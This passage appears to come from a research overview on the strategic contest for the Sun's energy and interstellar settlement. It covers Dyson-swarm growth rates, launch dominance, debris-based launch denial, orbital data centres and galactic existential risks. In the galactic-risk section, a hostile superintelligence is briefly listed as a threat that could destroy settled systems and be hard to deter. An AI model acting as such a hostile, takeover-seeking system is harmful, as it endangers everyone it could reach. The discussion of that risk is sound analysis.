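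What matters is how long the lead is compared with the doubling time. Suppose two actors start with equal investments, grow at the same steady rate, leave each other alone and stop when they have used all the sunlight. The first mover's final share is then:

| Doubling time | Rival starts 3 months late | Rival starts 1 year late | Rival starts 4 years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 51% | 53% | 64% |
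| 1 year | 54% | 67% | 94% |
| 1 month | 89% | 99.98% | Practically all |

The first mover has to be about six and a half doublings ahead to end up with 99 per cent of the Sun's energy. If collectors double every year, that is a lead of about six and a half years, which a competent rival should be able to prevent. If they double every month, the lead is less than seven months. So people who expect collectors to double very quickly should also expect a single winner, unless the competitors start almost together.

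Stone thinks a lead could be even more valuable than this for two reasons. One is that the first mover might hide it. An asteroid-mining company needs solar panels anyway, and collectors a few millimetres thick would be nearly invisible from Earth if they were edge-on to it. The company could also work on the far side of the Sun. Stone puts the chance that anyone could hide a lead at only about 20 per cent, and he doesn't expect the secrecy to last long. His scenario doesn't require secrecy. One or two companies openly come to dominate asteroid mining, and when they begin to build solar collectors, their existing refineries and asteroid claims give them a lead of about five years.

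The other reason is that an actor can shade its rival's collectors by putting its own closer to the Sun. Moving inwards also saves material, since at half the distance a quarter of the area catches the same light. Each side would have a reason to build closer in than the other, until the heat stopped them. A flat black plate facing the Sun would settle at about 60°C at the Earth's distance and about 770°C at a tenth of it, which is hot enough to melt aluminium. Stone concludes that the actor with the best design might win, and that a stable division of the Sun among several owners is less likely. But shading somebody's collectors is an obvious act of aggression, and the victim would know exactly where the collectors blocking its light were. Several owners might keep the peace because each could wreck the others' swarms.

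### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one

Tom Davidson reaches part of the same conclusion through economics. In his model of one country outgrowing the rest, the followers catch up once the leader hits the limits of technology. In an essay for Forethought, he suggests that the leader could prevent this while it is still ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. His main example is the sunlight that misses the Earth, though he also mentions the high seas and patents.

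Suppose the United States briefly has 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. If everyone stays on Earth, other countries copy the technology and the US share falls. If the United States claims 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it still leads, other countries can copy all its technology and will still have only a tenth of the energy. Davidson thinks a country with nearly all of the solar system could plausibly go on to control everything beyond it.

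This works even if the country takes only its share, as long as it does so when that share is unusually large.

Davidson leaves open whether a leading country could take a larger share of space than its share of world output. If a country had 60 per cent of world output, one might expect it to get 60 per cent of space, especially since the others could see that letting it have everything would put them at its mercy, and might fight for their part. But the leading country might persuade them that it would respect their independence, or a small advantage might win it nearly all of space in a winner-takes-all race. Davidson says that without such a race, space could only make permanent a dominance that the country already had.

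The value of a head start depends on how fast the collectors double. A bloc with 60 per cent of the initial investment that starts at the same time as everyone else ends with 60 per cent of the sunlight. If its collectors double every month and it starts three months early, it ends with 92 per cent. At the yearly doubling that Davidson expects at first, the same head start would give it only 64 per cent. The race would become winner-takes-all only later, if doubling times became much shorter before the bloc's rivals started.

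Nobody has a recognised title to the Sun's energy, although Stone believes present law would let a company build a swarm. The owner of 90 per cent would also have to defend its collectors for as long as it wanted to keep them, against rivals who would by then have equally good technology. It probably could, because it would have nine times as much energy as all its rivals together.

### Who can get off the Earth

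All of this assumes that a latecomer can at least reach space. The United States already launches far more than any other country. American rockets made 195 launches in 2025, according to the space blog Behind the Black, and SpaceX made 168 of them. The company launched more often than the rest of the world combined and carried over 70 per cent of all payload sent into orbit.

Much of this was SpaceX launching its own Starlink internet satellites. Without them, China launches more often than the United States, according to *Space Race in the 21st Century* by the think tank SCSP. But the Starlink launches are also evidence of cheap rockets. By SCSP's figures, a kilogram costs about ten times as much to launch on China's Long March 2D as on SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9.

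The gap could widen greatly. Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord* (2026), introduced a podcast episode in November in which Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discussed how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. This depends on Starship, the very large, fully reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing. They also discussed whether the United States could then "pull up the ladder" and lock its rivals out of space. Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, is to include interceptors in orbit, and an interceptor that can hit an ascending missile could presumably also hit a rocket carrying mining equipment.

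Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, firing lasers at them from the ground, or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to shut others out but hold back from using it. That restraint seems plausible while the stakes are satellites. It is harder to be confident that a government would hold back if it believed that the whole solar system was at stake and that its lead would last only a few years.

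A lead in launches brings other advantages that involve no force. Parrack and Davidson's list includes scarce orbital slots, more chances to try things and improve them, experience with robots in space, and mass that machines make in space, so it doesn't have to be launched from Earth. They also considered whether a lead in space could compensate the United States if China pulled ahead on Earth during an industrial explosion. If so, a country that lost the first of Stone's contests, but not decisively, could still win the second.

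A state with fewer rockets than its rivals might try to stop everyone from launching. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note that looks about two decades ahead, Fin Moorhouse asked whether debris could stop rockets from leaving Earth. The usual worry is Kessler syndrome, in which collisions in orbit produce fragments that cause more collisions. Moorhouse thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years of an industrial explosion if operators keep breaking traffic and disposal rules and nobody gets much better at avoiding debris or cleaning it up.

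He does not expect it to trap anyone on Earth. It would ruin satellites, because they stay in the crowded orbits for years, but it would barely raise the cost of launching through those orbits. He also doesn't think that deliberately blowing up large satellites would block departures, though it could close some routes for a time.

Moorhouse is somewhat more concerned about an actor that launches huge quantities of fine debris. An actor that already had a self-sustaining base beyond the Earth could use debris to stop others from following, and so keep a first-mover advantage that it would otherwise lose. He estimates that about a million tons of ordinary debris, in the worst mix of sizes and altitudes, would make conventional launches unfeasible without better protection. That is nearly 70 times the mass of everything people now have in orbit. But shielding could defeat even large deliberate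 releases, and an actor would find it hard to put thousands of tons of debris into orbit quickly or secretly. Debris therefore looks like a poor way to take control of the Sun's energy, and whoever could launch that much material would probably gain more by launching solar collectors.

### Data centres in orbit

The plan closest to a first step towards a swarm is to put AI data centres in space. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio frequencies, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX describing the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The term, which comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, means a civilisation that can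 use all the energy its star produces.

The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. The approval is conditional and defers part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines and got generous deadlines instead. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists them: one satellite by November 2033, 10 per cent of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Nine companies, five of them American, plan to put data centres in orbit, but so far the FCC has approved only SpaceX's plan.

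A million satellites would still be a tiny part of a Dyson swarm. Each would measure 70 to 75 metres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Even if every satellite were a solid square of solar panels 75 metres on a side, together they would intercept only about 7.7 trillion watts. That is less than half of present human energy use and about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output. Growing from there to a full swarm would take about 45 doublings.

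The satellites would also come from factories on Earth. They would not mine anything or build more satellites, so they would lack the feedback loop that makes a head start in space so valuable. They would matter indirectly to a later contest, by giving companies a commercial reason to build thousands of rockets and learn how to run large solar-powered machines in orbit.

Whether even this happens soon depends on launch prices. A solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, but it has to be launched first. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the present cost of reaching orbit at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. At about $250, solar power in space would cost the same as off-grid solar power on Earth, and at about $100 the whole data centre could compete with one on the ground. The $100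 estimate allows for chips that fail in orbit, where nobody can replace them, although the real failure rate is uncertain.

Parrack, the report's lead author, and his colleagues think Starship could bring costs down far enough within three to five years if its development stays roughly on schedule. They doubt that data centres in orbit will hold a meaningful share of computing power before 2030. In their slow scenario, SpaceX launches about four gigawatts of orbital data centres in 2031, whereas forecasters expect perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centres on the ground by 2030. SpaceX's competitors are years behind. China's Long March 9, the closest match to Starship, is not due to fly before 2030, although China has already put 12 computing satellites into orbit and run an AI model on them.

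One company now owns both the leading rocket and, since it acquired xAI, a frontier AI developer. This makes it easier to take seriously Stone's worry about a mining company gradually becoming the owner of the Sun, since those are two of the things such a company would need.

### Whether the contest would get as far as the Sun

Most of the rest do not exist. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx have together brought back about 125 grams of asteroid. Start-ups such as AstroForge and Karman+ have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids, but nobody runs a refinery in space, let alone a factory that can build another factory. One of Stone's critics compared the gap between present research and a self-copying industry in the asteroid belt to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. Closing that gap quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme,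 which would be hard to hide. The same critic doubted that a single actor could hold its position permanently, because sending power and data between planets is difficult and radiation constantly damages equipment.

An intelligence explosion might close this gap in a few years, so the objection is mostly about timing, but it counts against the idea of a secret head start. It also means the first self-copying factories will almost certainly be on Earth, where the mines, workers and power stations already are.

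Another critic argued that rivals would not wait. Anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could also build it on the ground, and everyone with that ability would be racing to expand. Because a one-year gap would be decisive, no capable state would allow one. The critic compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Some evidence suggests that the large powers do respond to each other in space. Abramson, Blanc and colleagues (2026) warn in *Blind Spot Indicators for Space*, a study for RAND, that the American military advantage there has been eroding as China invests more.

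Stone answers that a gap could open even among alert competitors. A country that is losing on Earth might put all its resources into space while the others are fighting for survival or think the cost absurd. A country with mines and factories already in space could also expand there faster than its rivals could follow. The launch figures support this, since a rival with 1 per cent of the world's launch capacity may be unable to keep up, however much it wants to. But that rival would have years of warning, and it could still threaten the leader's cities with nuclear missiles.

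Davidson raised the most damaging objection to Stone's 30 per cent. He guesses that there is so much room for growth on Earth that accelerating growth would produce a decisive strategic advantage before anyone needed to leave. If so, he told Stone, it is unclear whether the contest for the Sun adds much.

Davidson's equation for accelerating growth fits this guess. A leader that starts 25 per cent ahead has 26 times its rival's output once its own output has grown 100-fold, and sunlight on Earth could power that much growth. The leader would then go into space with 96 per cent of the two countries' combined output, so the contest for the Sun would already be decided. Leaks of technology could keep the two countries' output much closer. Control of the Sun's energy therefore matters most if knowledge leaks quickly enough to prevent a winner on Earth but rockets and factories in space spread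 less easily.

Stone doesn't think economic strength on Earth would be enough, because no economy on the planet could match the energy of a Dyson swarm. But he accepts that intelligence might be enough. He says that if he controlled a swarm with the help of human-level AI and somebody on Earth had a superintelligence, he would be scared.

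## The view that the greater danger begins with interstellar settlement

Jordan Stone argues that some disasters could spread across a whole galaxy, and that every new settlement adds people who might start one. He expects the contest for the future to end on Earth or around the Sun. But if nobody seized either after the intelligence explosion, and several states at peace with one another started sending ships to the stars, he would regard the outcome as a failure. Many people would call humanity safe at that point, because they would think no single disaster could reach everybody.

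### How far a disaster can spread

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, sorts threats by how far they can travel. Supervolcanoes, asteroid impacts, nuclear war and a runaway greenhouse effect ruin one planet. A colony on Mars that could feed itself would survive any of them. (Stone doesn't see this as a reason to hurry, since almost none of these disasters would leave the Earth less habitable than Mars already is.)

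Other threats can kill everyone around one or a few stars. A star can flare or explode, engineers might damage one while trying to extract its matter, and an enemy could fire very powerful lasers from another system. People can outlast these dangers by spreading further.

Galactic existential risks are events that could destroy a civilisation's prospects however many star systems it occupies, so spreading further doesn't protect against them. Most of them spread by themselves, so someone needs only enough power to start one. The table below gives Stone's guesses for the main ones, and its last column multiplies the two before it.

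| Threat | Chance that it is real | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% | 16% |

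Somebody could turn a self-replicating probe into a weapon by programming it to build lasers and fire at any planet that shows signs of technology. Stone takes the idea from the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross, who pointed out that somebody only has to do this once. A harmless probe might also become dangerous through copying errors. Engineers could largely prevent those errors by checking the probe's program against stored copies, but they could not prevent somebody from building the weapon on purpose.

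Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, enough energy in a small enough volume might tip a tiny region into a lower state, a process called vacuum decay. That region would then grow at about the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Nobody would see it coming, because no light from it would arrive before it did.

Stone's 50 per cent estimate for vacuum decay is probably too high for his purpose. He based it on a survey of physicists, and it is roughly the chance that our vacuum could decay at all. The physicists thought it significantly less likely that any technology could trigger the decay. Stone replies that sufficiently advanced technology should be able to cause anything the laws of physics permit. The essay *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that our vacuum could decay at about 90 per cent, but the chance that even a galaxy-wide civilisation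 could trigger this on purpose at only about 25 per cent. Triggering it with the resources of the solar system alone looks very unlikely.

A hostile superintelligence could use any of these methods. Stone doubts that a friendly superintelligence elsewhere in the galaxy could protect people from it, because destroying things is easier than building them. A country takes centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy it within an hour. An AI that did not care about its own survival would be especially hard to deter.

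If the ten risks on Stone's full list were independent, his guesses would make it 99.6 per cent likely that at least one is both real and fatal. But the three largest depend heavily on whether attackers can beat defenders in space, so if he is wrong about one of them, he is probably wrong about the others. Stone later said he was about 60 per cent sure that such risks are real and that some kinds of uncoordinated expansion would make a disaster inevitable. He thinks the usual estimate in the effective altruism movement, where much of this debate takes place, is about 25 per cent.

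### Why more settlements could mean more risk

The usual argument for settling space is that it disperses people. Gottlieb (2023) sets out this argument in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* A catastrophe can end humanity only if it reaches every place where people live. Colonies in space would make those places independent, so a catastrophe in one need not cause a catastrophe in another. Colonies therefore make extinction much less likely. If local disasters have a 10 per cent chance of destroying any given star system, the chance that they destroy all of six independent systems is one in a million.

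The argument works only for disasters that strike settlements independently. Gottlieb accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that an AI with the wrong goals, if capable of taking over the Earth, would probably take over the colonies too. Galactic existential risks are an even harder problem, because each new settlement is another place where such a disaster could begin.

Let p be the probability that a star system ever starts a galactic disaster, and let N be the number of settled systems. A given system has a 1 − p chance of never starting one. If the systems act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is

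1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−pN), which means that only the product of p and N matters.

| Settled systems | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion | p = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | Practically zero |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 billion | Practically certain | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 billion, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way | Practically certain | Practically certain | 9.5% |

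Stone gives one in a million as an example. The culprits might be people who believe the universe contains more suffering than happiness, or physicists whose experiment goes wrong. Keeping the total risk for 100 billion systems at 1 per cent would require a risk of about one in ten trillion per system.

The risk also builds up over time. If each of a billion systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of starting a disaster, one of them will do so about every thousand years. Such a lasting risk makes surviving today's dangers less valuable, as the philosopher David Thorstad argues.

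Dispersal protects people from local disasters but exposes them to galactic ones. Suppose again that local disasters have a 10 per cent chance of destroying any given system, and that each system has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a galactic disaster. A civilisation with one system has about a 10 per cent chance of dying out. With six systems, the chance falls to its minimum, about seven in a million. With 105,000 systems it is back at 10 per cent, and with a million it is 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, but unless each system's chance of starting a galactic disaster is extremely small, the first few settlements provide nearly all the protection and later ones increase the danger.

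The formula is sound, but Stone's conclusion that the total risk is "effectively 100%" depends on the assumption that galactic disasters are possible. If physics rules them out, p is zero and settling more systems adds no risk. The same physics applies in every system, so adding systems doesn't change the probability that such disasters are possible. If there is a 25 per cent chance that anyone could trigger vacuum decay, the risk from deliberate vacuum decay can't exceed 25 per cent, even with a billion systems.

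The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that weapons able to destroy a galaxy are unreasonable speculation. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), he calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10^50 joules, which is what you would get by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. This is a good objection to a giant bomb, but a weaker one to a self-replicating probe, which gathers energy as it travels, or to vacuum decay, which releases its own.

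Ćirković also appeals to the "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk. That is traditionally the risk of a large asteroid strike, about one in a hundred million per year. The test is reasonable for one planet, but if a billion star systems each ran a risk of that size of starting a galactic disaster, there would be about ten such disasters a year.

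Stone's assumption that systems act independently, which rests on the distance between them, is easier to challenge. Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kevin Kohler, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can control only the territory a message can reach in about three months. Light takes 17 times as long to reach Proxima Centauri. But settlers could take copies of one constitution-enforcing AI, which would not need orders from home. Every system would then be about equally safe, and the risk for a billion of them might not be much greater than the risk for one. However, every system would also share any flaw in the constitution.

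### Attack and defence between stars

Stone's argument also requires that nobody can stop a disaster once it has begun. This is true of vacuum decay as far as anyone knows, but a star system might be able to fight off probes or a hostile AI. It would be in a strong position if space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding a place requires far fewer resources than taking it.

In 2025 Stone expected attackers to win. He could not conceive of a defence against a probe that studied its target's defences and redesigned itself to beat them. Most people he had talked to disagreed, and he invited readers to change his mind. He later estimated that the balance in wars over stellar energy favoured defence by about 1 to 5, and possibly by as much as 1 to 20. At 1 to 5, a defender could use a fifth of its Dyson swarm to hold off an attacker using all of an equally large one.

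Distance is the defender's main advantage. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its laser beams take another century to arrive. It must then wait a third century to learn whether they worked, and by then the defender may have rebuilt. The defender has energy and materials close at hand. It can also surround its system with a cloud of debris, which would absorb the first shots and warn it to move its equipment.

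An attacker that wants to occupy the system has to stop there. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay by Beren Millidge on why this is hard. A missile can hit its target at full speed, but an invasion ship has to carry fuel for braking, which adds to the mass that has to be accelerated. If a ship's exhaust leaves at 3 per cent of the speed of light, braking from 10 per cent takes about 27 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives.

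Ćirković adds that an attacker would gain little. Defenders about to lose could destroy everything of value except the star, and the galaxy has billions of other, undefended stars.

These arguments apply best to well-established systems. Stone thinks settlers who have just arrived would be easy targets for perhaps 20 years, until they had built a simple swarm. Even a finished swarm may be vulnerable, because very large, efficient structures can't dodge. An attacker who only wanted to kill the people in a system could do so by flooding it with radiation, although this would not capture the swarm if AI systems were running it.

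Closer to Earth, attackers may have the advantage. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in weapons, in moving equipment through space and in tracking objects there all favour attackers in space today. Any advantage that defenders gain from distances of many light-years does not apply in Earth orbit.

A ratio of 1 to 5 would not make a system invulnerable either, because six equal systems acting together could overwhelm a seventh. An aggressor that filled thousands of empty systems with its own machines would therefore be dangerous to any neighbour without allies.

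Stone's change of mind still weakens his original case. If defence is strong, self-replicating machines and hostile superintelligences, the two largest risks on his list, are less likely to destroy a whole galaxy. Strong defence does not reduce the risk of vacuum decay, because whoever triggers it is not trying to hold territory.

### Who keeps the stars

Strong defence would make wars rarer, but it would also make the first division of star systems very hard to change. William MacAskill makes this point in his Forethought essay on how early events could have lasting effects. If each group can hold what it has, that division could last indefinitely. Owners might trade systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

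MacAskill considers several ways to make that first division. Under "finders keepers", the stars would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would give them to whoever was richest. A carefully designed procedure might be fairer, but a mistake in its design could last as long as the division did.

Under finders keepers, Davidson's argument about the Sun's energy would also apply to other stars. A bloc that claimed most of the nearby systems during a temporary lead would keep them after its rivals caught up. At a ratio of 1 to 5, an attacker would need five times the resources the bloc used to defend a system.

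Strong defence would also protect cruel societies. Stone applies his cumulative argument here too, and thinks that with billions of independent systems, some would almost certainly use their star's energy to create digital minds that suffer. Neighbours who wanted to stop this would face the same 1 to 5 disadvantage as any other attacker.

### The case for staying at home

The political scientist Daniel Deudney sees danger well before anyone leaves the solar system. According to *Not so dark skies*, a defence of space settlement in The Space Review, his book *Dark Skies* (2020) concludes that people should not settle space at all, or at least not for several centuries. Perkovich (2022) quotes him as saying that, for the foreseeable future, "our best strategy is to stay home" and put the Earth in better order. Deudney still favours uses of space that serve nuclear security and environmental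 protection.

Gottlieb summarises six dangers that Deudney expects from settlement. Settlement would create new occasions for war, and it would give people the means to steer asteroids towards the Earth as well as away from it. It would weaken the restraints on dangerous technologies, make totalitarian rule more likely, turn settlers into beings with alien bodies and values, and lead to inventions whose risks nobody can yet foresee.

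Some of these dangers look less serious than others. Colonies would make it easier to throw an asteroid at the Earth, but Gottlieb points out that they would also make it easier to deflect natural ones, so the total risk might go down. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney also worries that the Earth could not stop distant colonies from building hostile AI. Gottlieb replies that people will probably build superintelligence before or while settling space. That reply is convincing if an intelligence explosion is near.

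Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, accepts that expansion into space carries strategic risks but sees no compelling reason to think that it leads towards either utopia or extinction. He adds that staying on a planet in crisis is risky too. His argument is a fair answer to Deudney's fears about Mars. Distance alone would not prevent a common government, because a message takes hours to cross the solar system, less time than a letter needed to cross the United States in 1787.

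The philosopher Émile P. Torres makes a case centred on distance in a Nautilus essay published under the name Phil Torres. Torres argues that settlers would adapt to different worlds and redesign their bodies and minds until they became separate species with separate ideologies. They would find it hard to understand each other and even harder to trust each other. Each would arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would take this as preparation for an attack and arm themselves in turn, a pattern political scientists call the security dilemma.

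On Earth, governments can keep such fears under control by punishing violence. Torres thinks that no government could do this between stars. The star Gliese 581 is about 20 light-years away, so a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach it, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back. Torres expects deterrence to fail too, because the victim of an attack might not know which of billions of civilisations to punish, and a species that feared a future attack might strike first. In the journal *Futures*, Torres concluded that people should delay settlement, and "the longer the delay, the better" (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018).

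Ćirković replies that aggression comes from natural selection, and that beings who design their own minds could leave it behind. They could, but some might design themselves to be aggressive, and Torres's argument does not depend on everyone being violent. Ćirković's stronger objection is that people who stay on Earth will also redesign themselves and disagree, and their enemies will be much closer. If diversity leads to war, Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth too, a conclusion Ćirković finds repugnant.

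Torres's argument that fear would lead to first strikes is also weaker if defence has the advantage. The distances that prevent a common government also prevent a quick victory, so a species that attacked out of fear would probably fail to destroy its target and would give it a real reason to fight back. This would deter all attackers except those who did not care about surviving, such as a cult willing to trigger vacuum decay.

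Aliens complicate the case for staying at home. If humans leave the galaxy empty, another species may settle it, and if Torres is right about war, Earth would be an easy target. Aliens are also a problem for Stone's argument. If the risks he describes already exist in a billion alien systems, a few thousand human ones would add almost nothing to the total. He therefore bases his advice on the assumption that no other intelligent life currently exists in the universe.

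### Rules before the first departure

Stone concludes that people can settle other stars, but that before the first departure they need a system of government that can prevent galactic disasters. It would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would have to know every way to cause a galactic disaster, detect anyone trying to cause one, and be able to stop them. It would also need some way to deal with new alien civilisations.

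Stone admits that this is close to a description of God, and that the plan sounds authoritarian. He thinks the plan may require a superintelligence. It could also produce the outcome it is meant to prevent, because a system that nobody can escape or overthrow would be a permanent tyranny over every settled star if its makers chose the wrong rules. Stone hopes that a long period of reflection before anyone leaves would reveal a better solution, or make people wise enough not to need one.

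A commenter on Stone's essay argued that people will almost certainly build a superintelligence before they have an interstellar civilisation, and that it would control everything inside that civilisation, so nobody there could start a disaster. Stone replied that the important moment is when settlement becomes impossible to stop. He thought this could happen before anyone built a superintelligence, because AI might speed up technology enough for somebody to launch a mission first.

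Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission carrying people. An intelligence explosion could make that happen much sooner, and a probe could start a settlement without people on board.

The effects of the first departure may be reversible. Stone thinks later, faster ships could probably overtake a slow one and invite its settlers to join whatever system of government people had agreed on by then. The settlers might refuse, and if defence is strong, nobody could easily force them to join. But nothing launched later could catch a self-replicating probe travelling at nearly the speed of light before it arrived.

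Stone's argument therefore implies that the best chance to prevent a galactic disaster would come while everyone able to launch a fast probe still lived in the solar system, within a few hours of Earth by radio. If one government or AI had already gained control by then, it would decide what the rules were, if any.

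## How fast industry could spread beyond Earth

That chance ends once somebody can launch a fast probe, and estimates of how soon this could happen differ by centuries. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks a vast population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) estimates that just surrounding the Sun with collectors would probably take much more than 1,000 years.

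Sending a probe to another star requires inventing the machines, setting up a first self-replicating factory in space, letting it grow, and then accelerating the probe. Most published figures cover only the growth, on the assumption that the machines already exist.

### Taking Mercury apart

Much of this debate starts from a schedule in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to know whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, because if that is easy, the absence of visible aliens is more puzzling. They asked what known physics allows, not what will happen, and assumed that people can eventually copy anything nature does and automate any task. They expected self-copying machines and AI within "the next few millennia", and their schedule starts only when those machines exist.

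Their plan is to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. Mercury is close to the Sun and about 70 per cent metal. Half its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, or a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. A film a few hundred times thinner, held up by struts, would do, so material is not the problem. The work goes round in a loop:

1. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels.
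2. A tenth of the power throws rock into space with electric launchers, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into refining or is waste.
3. Factories turn half of the rock into collectors. This takes five years from mine to orbit.
4. The new collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into usable power and beam it back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

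Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes. The estimate of more than 1,000 years was based on dismantling Jupiter, which would take the Sun's entire output for 800 years, and on comparisons with building cathedrals and the Great Wall of China. Neither basis applies to machines that use a small planet to build more machines.

Some of the assumptions in the 31-year schedule are cautious, such as the five years and the wasted half of the planet, but another is more generous. Armstrong and Sandberg count the energy that mining and refining use, but not the time and material needed to build the mines, launchers and refineries. On their figures, the first square kilometre of panels could power the lifting of about a million tonnes of rock a year, but someone would also have to supply all the equipment to handle it.

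### Why five years is not the doubling time

Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, or about 275 years at five years each. The five years in this schedule therefore can't be the doubling time, though Jordan Stone, whose argument about the Sun draws on the schedule, has described them as essentially that.

The five years are a delay. A million tonnes of rock a year yields about 135 square kilometres of collectors, so each square kilometre pays for 135 more every year, but they arrive five years late. If A is the collecting area and t is the time in years, then

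dA/dt = 135 × A(t − 5)

Growth settles at a steady rate s, where s × e^(5s) = 135. That gives s ≈ 0.98 per year, a doubling about every eight and a half months. The published schedule gives nearly the same answer. Its 31 years, plus five for the last collectors to reach orbit, cover 55 doublings of just under eight months each.

Shortening the delay speeds growth a great deal, though less than proportionally. With a delay of one year, the same equation gives a doubling time of ten weeks and a full swarm in about eleven years. With a delay of one month, the doubling time falls to 12 days and the swarm is complete in less than two years. Stone thinks advanced robots might turn asteroid material into a collector within days or weeks. But the equation leaves out the launchers and refineries, which would also have to double every 12 days to sustain the one-month case.

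Stone himself estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years. He bases this mainly on his version of the model, which adds the resources needed for refining and tries asteroids instead of Mercury. He has not published that model, partly because he worries about showing people that swarms are easier to build than they thought, so nobody else can check the range.

### Launching the probes

The paper's title refers to the six hours a finished swarm would have to run to launch two fusion-powered probes at each galaxy they could reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator that copies itself on arrival. The rest of the probe has a mass of 15 tonnes, mostly fuel for braking from 80 per cent of the speed of light. A fixed launcher in the solar system accelerates the probes, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half its energy ends up in them.

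The launcher could be a coilgun, a long row of electromagnets. To accelerate a probe to even half the speed of light at a thousand times Earth's gravity, a coilgun would have to be longer than the distance from the Sun to Jupiter. Lasers or particle beams would not need such a long barrel. Armstrong and Sandberg also warn that dust inside the Milky Way may prevent launches straight from the Sun to other galaxies, in which case the probes would need a staging point outside the densest dust.

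The replicator's mass of 30 grams matters more than any of this. Armstrong and Sandberg base the figure on nature, where a one-gram acorn grows into a tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that needed 500 years to copy itself. Using the heavier replicator raises the estimate from six hours to 11,400 years.

Reaching only the nearest stars takes one probe rather than 1.5 billion. Launching one with a 30-gram replicator and a fission rocket to brake from half the speed of light would use about as much energy as humanity now consumes in a year and a half. An industry a thousand times larger than ours could supply that in half a day, long before it had built a swarm. With a 500-tonne replicator, the launch would use 26 million years of present consumption, or about two minutes of a full swarm's output. So if replicators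 can be tiny, probes may leave well before anyone controls the Sun's energy. If they must be heavy, fast departures have to wait until a large part of a swarm exists, and whoever owns it has much more say over who leaves.

### Forty-eight doublings

Suppose an industry in space starts with a million tonnes (10^9 kg), enough to fill 10,000 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kg, which is about 3.3 × 10^14, or 2^48.2, times as much, so the industry has to double about 48 times to match it.

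| Doubling time | Time to a thousandth of Mercury's mass | Time to Mercury's mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9 months | 11 months |
| 1 month | 3 years | 4 years |
| 8 months | 25 years | 32 years |
| 1 year | 38 years | 48 years |
| 2 years | 76 years | 96 years |
| 5 years | 191 years | 241 years |

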